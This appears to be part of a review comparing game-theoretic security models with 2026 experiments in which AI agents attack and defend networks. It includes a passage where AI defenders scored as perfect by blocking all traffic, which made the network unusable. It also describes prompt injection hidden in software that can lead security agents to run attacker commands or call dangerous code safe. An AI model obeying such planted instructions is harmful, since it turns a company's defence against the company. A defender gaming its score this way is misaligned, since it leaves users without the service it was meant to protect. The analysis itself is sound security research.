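Most of the games in the earlier sections have one attacker, who always picks its best option, and a defender who knows what the attacker wants. Many of their numbers are illustrative. Critics of security games object to all of this, and modellers have replies, each of which involves a trade-off. Since early 2026, the models can also be compared with evidence from experiments in which AI agents attack and defend working networks, and from a wave of AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

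### When the defender has the wrong payoffs

The company with two servers did best by announcing that its analyst would watch the database on 51% of nights, which cut its loss to 0.51 a night. That plan assumes the attacker values the two servers equally. If the attacker can sell access to the database for twice as much, it expects to gain 0.98 by attacking the database and 0.51 by attacking the web server, so it attacks the database every night and the company loses 1.47 a night.

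A defender who doubts its estimate can plan for the worst case. If the analyst watches the database on 75% of nights, the company loses 0.75 on average from an attack on either server, whatever the attacker wants. If the original estimate was right, this plan loses 0.24 more a night than relying on the estimate would. The company must still know its own losses and list every target, because the guarantee doesn't cover a third server it forgot.

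In *Cybersecurity AI*, the defender plans for the worst case because it doesn't know where the intruder is. It chooses how often to inspect each point in the network to minimise the intruder's best chance of success over all starting points and paths. In one example, it makes 67% of its inspections at one point and 33% at another, which holds the intruder's chance of success to 3.5%. But the researchers assume that the intruder moves two steps, on average, between inspections, so the plan doesn't cover the worst case for speed.

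Attackers also differ in what limits them. The Golden Gate Institute notes that a shortage of intelligence about the target usually limits state spies, while technical skill limits ransomware gangs more. Fear of retaliation restrains only some groups. A model can include several types of attacker, but the defender then has to estimate how common each type is.

### Players who make mistakes

Experiments in psychology and economics show that people often fail to choose their best option. *Quantal response* models build this in by making better options more likely without making them certain. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, apply the idea to a defender who divides a budget between two sites, after which the attacker hits the site where it can do more damage. The defender chooses a division r with probability

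σ(r) = e^(−λL(r)) / Σ e^(−λL(r′))

where L(r) is the expected loss from that division, the sum runs over all possible divisions r′, and λ measures how reliably the defender chooses well. At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches perfect choice.

Suppose the budget is 2, each site is worth 1, and an attack on a site succeeds with probability e^(−spending). An even split leaves an expected loss of 0.37, while putting everything on one site leaves the other open and loses 1. If these are the only three options, the results are:

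| λ | Chance of choosing the even split | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.42 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.37 |

Azim and Abdallah leave the attacker's mistakes to future work, but those can matter more. In the alarm game, a defender who commits to investigating 60% of the strong detector's alarms deters every rational attacker, because attacking then loses 0.08 on average. That loss is so small that an attacker with λ = 5 still attacks 40% of the time. If would-be attackers make up a fifth of events, these mistakes raise the defender's loss per 10,000 events from 300 to about 4,400. Investigating every alarm keeps the defender's loss to about 570, because attacking then loses 0.8 and few attackers make a mistake that large. A defender who investigates just enough alarms to deter a rational attacker is therefore relying on attackers to avoid even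 small mistakes.

The drawback of quantal response is its extra parameter, λ. Nobody knows its value for ransomware gangs, let alone for AI agents, and a modeller who can adjust it freely can explain away many failed predictions. Quantal response also lacks the guarantee that worst-case design provides.

Neither reply supplies the missing measurements, such as how far attackers can wear down defensive AI. Without them, the models' conclusions about direction can still hold, for example that cheaper attempts lead to more attacks, but their exact thresholds are unreliable.

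### Guiding agents with an equilibrium

*Cybersecurity AI*, published in January 2026, uses an equilibrium to guide an AI agent that is trying to break into a system. A language model turns the agent's log into a graph of possible attack steps. A program then solves the inspection game on this graph in under 5 milliseconds, and a summary of the solution goes into the agent's instructions. The process repeats about every five agent turns. The language models built a graph in less than a minute, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for a human expert, and found 70–90% of the steps that the experts marked.

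The researchers ran 44 attacks, each limited to 40 minutes, on a practice server with a well-known flaw from 2014. The agent succeeded in 2 of 15 runs without guidance, 3 of 15 when a fixed template turned the equilibrium into advice, and 6 of 14 when a language model wrote the advice. If guidance made no difference, a gap as large as that between 2 of 15 and 6 of 14 would still appear by chance about 11% of the time. Most of the gain came from having a language model write the advice. The researchers did not test a language model's summary without an equilibrium behind it, so the contribution of the game theory is unclear.

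They also held contests in which each team had one agent to attack the other team's server and one to defend its own. These are the results against a team with no guidance:

| Who gets guidance | First task: won / lost | Second task: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33% / 43% | 19% / 24% |
| Defender only | 57% / 29% | 25% / 15% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 53% / 24% | 14% / 32% |
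| Both, with one shared graph | 38% / 33% | 52% / 29% |

The rest were draws. Guidance helped defenders and seemed to hurt attackers, perhaps because the equilibrium came from an out-of-date graph and a guided attacker kept pursuing a route that the other team had already closed. But the samples are small and come from two tasks that the researchers rate "very easy". The researchers report 25 matches per pairing, but the percentages fit about 20 (57.1% and 28.6% are 12 and 6 out of 21).

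### AI attackers against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, April 2026) ran attacks on the same practice networks with and without an AI defender. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 targets when there was no defender. A defender on a single machine made almost no difference. A separate defender on each machine stopped the attacker completely, as did one central defender with access to all of them. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 30 separate defenders cost $63 to run and the central one cost $1.31.

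However, the defenders achieved this by setting the firewalls to block traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The score counted only captured targets, so a network that nobody could use counted as perfectly defended. Blocking traffic by default would also be the best strategy in a game model whose payoffs leave out disruption.

Results on the larger practice networks were mixed. On one with about 20 machines, an Opus 4.6 defender cut the number of machines the attacker took over by 45% and slowed the attacker threefold. A smaller model, built to run on a company's own hardware, detected the attacker ten times faster but lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. It had not changed the passwords, and it locked itself out.

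The June study, by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, reused two of these networks for 20 runs of about six hours. Opus 4.6 always attacked, in the style of one of five known state-backed groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or the smaller model, and it had a 30-minute head start:

| Network | Defender | Runs the attacker won | Machines taken, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
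| Company | Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 4.6 |
| Company | Smaller model | 5 of 5 | 9.8 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Military | Smaller model | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome. On the company network, an intruder could move easily between machines, and several tools still had their original passwords, while the military network separated its parts with internal barriers. Two networks are too few to show which difference mattered. The outcomes also differed slightly less than the scores suggest, because an attacker that took two machines counted as the winner on the company network but as the loser on the military one, where the breach came after the defender's session had ended.

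Fast detection wasn't enough to protect the defender. In the run with the quickest detection, after eight minutes, the attacker still took all 12 machines. Changing the original passwords on the security tools helped most. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to send commands to the machines it was meant to protect. The software was therefore worth attacking for its wide access, like the defender's AI in the models where both sides fight for control of it, although here the attacker got in with a password.

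In these runs, all five imitated groups began with the same scans and password guesses, and they differed only after they had got deep into a network. If many attackers use the same AI, a defender may learn very little from early moves about which attacker it faces or what that attacker wants.

These experiments don't test an equilibrium. The researchers told the attackers to attack, so detection could not deter them, and neither side adapted between runs. Balassone and colleagues suggest letting the two sides train against each other but haven't tried it. Cadet and colleagues did train defenders to play FlipIt, but only in a simulation with one resource. Balassone and colleagues also used only one attacking model and one software framework, and several of them work for Alias Robotics, which developed both the framework and the smaller model.

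In *When AI Meets AI*, Li (2026) proposes combining the two lines of work in an AI defender that places decoys according to the equilibrium of a game against an AI attacker. The paper is a research proposal, and Li has not yet run the experiments or settled the formula for the players' payoffs.

### Predictions and the record

The game models predict more attacks when attempts become cheaper, and the evidence supports this. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to other AI models.

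The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms about breaches in October. Most firms reported an increase, and many put it at 30% to 100%. The size of the rise is less certain. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same survey, adds that Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents but no increase in critical ones, and that Sophos and Huntress saw no increase from the previous year.

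The autumn attacks look more like those in Ebel and Mitra's model, where AI lets the attacker make more attempts of the same quality. In Bono's model, the attacker also gets stronger attacks and weakens the defender's AI. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that attackers' tools look for exposed systems and try lists of weak passwords, and can find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. These reports don't measure whether attackers are also weakening defensive AI, so Bono's central mechanism remains untested.

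The NCSC forecast in 2025 that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Attacks did rise, but the centre's November statement points to poor passwords and other long-neglected weaknesses more than to missing fixes. However, Verizon found that software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier and ahead of stolen passwords, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The NCSC's annual count of 1,831 reported attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, can't settle the matter because, as ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* notes, it covers the year to the end of August and so stops just before the rise.

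Models of the race to repair flaws predict that finding them faster won't help much if patching can't keep up. The NCSC's advice is consistent with this. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the centre says that searching for flaws with AI is effective only in organisations with the processes and resources to manage what it finds. This is the agency's judgement, not a measurement. Majumdar and Chavan's repair model assumes that the defender fixes everything it finds before the next round. If the agency is right, that assumption will fail wherever those resources are missing.

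Writing a patch may take less time than checking and releasing it. BetaNews' *Cyber experts warn AI will accelerate attacks and overwhelm defenders in 2026* (2025) quotes the founder of the security firm Sysdig as saying that AI patched 61% of the flaws in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, taking 45 minutes on average with no human involved. Maintainers of real software still have to check each report, test the fix and release it.

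Bono's model predicts that breaches stay at the same level when AI becomes equally cheaper for both sides. October's rise may not contradict this, because the two sides may not have had equal access to AI. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers will press the advantage in 2026* (2025) quotes the chief executive of the security company HackerOne as saying that company rules and testing slow defenders' adoption of AI while attackers face no such delays. Bono's model also predicts extra breaches while a late defender catches up. The record doesn't yet show whether the gap between the two sides is temporary or lasting.

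There is a little evidence on whether attackers' effort is still scarce, which determines whether better detection on one route pushes them to another. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that a gang told an American company ready to pay a ransom that it was too busy and would return later. Suppose a gang spends 20 hours on each victim, 8 of them on breaking in and 12 on choosing targets, negotiating and laundering money. Even if AI makes the break-in instant, the gang can handle only two thirds more victims. A model with a single price per attempt leaves out this limit. The anecdote is weak evidence, but it fits Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that an attacker has a fixed amount of effort to divide.

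The evidence partly supports their advice to favour prevention as attackers improve. Passwords and internal barriers mattered more than quick detection in the June experiment, and the NCSC's advice in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* is mostly about prevention, such as keeping devices up to date, limiting administrators' access and making backups. Neither tests the stronger claim that a defender on a fixed budget should eventually spend nothing on detection.

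Several other predictions can't be tested with public data:

- *Deterrence.* Security teams can count the attacks they see but not those that a good detector discouraged.
- *Trust.* A test of the games over control of the defender's AI would need to know how much of the AI's advice analysts follow and how often attackers control it. None of the surveys and incident counts described here has both figures.
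- *Monoculture.* In October, AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites, and European governments took sites offline. The episode shows how much can depend on one piece of shared software, but it doesn't show that many defenders' AI models share a blind spot.

### Should defenders use AI agents at all?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, had AI agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI check outside software for security problems. Vendors often advertise this use, but the institute advised against it in 2026. Instructions hidden in the software could make an agent run an attacker's commands on the user's own machine, and the agents' existing safeguards didn't stop this. The weakness is general, because a language model takes in its instructions and the material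 it is examining as the same kind of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

AI Now concludes that better training won't remove the fault, and that organisations should keep such agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It also considers human approval an insufficient safeguard, because people who have to approve one request after another soon stop reading them. David Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group had similarly told IT Brew in 2025 that attackers can manipulate the AI systems meant to protect a company.

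Defenders who use agents reply that they can limit the damage. Digital Watch also reports that the NCSC advises running flaw-finding AI in an isolated test environment, with only the permissions it needs. That answers AI Now's worry about an agent that can run commands on important systems, but not its objection to using an agent's output for security decisions. A hidden instruction could still cause an isolated agent to report that a dangerous program is safe.

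The disagreement is partly about quantities. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of a breach in a year, and an AI agent halves it but gives attackers a new way in. The agent lowers the company's total risk only if the chance of a breach by the new route is below about 11%. If that chance is 2%, the total risk falls to 12%, and if it is 15%, the total rises to 23.5%. Isolating the agent can reduce the chance from 15% to 2%. Current tests don't show how high it is for real agents. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 0.2% of attacks on their trained agent succeeded in one test and 14% in another, but neither figure is a yearly risk.

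AI Now's advice also has a drawback if attackers keep using agents while defenders stop. The British government has decided to use agents. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a five-year programme to build automated national defences, and a pilot in which AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code.
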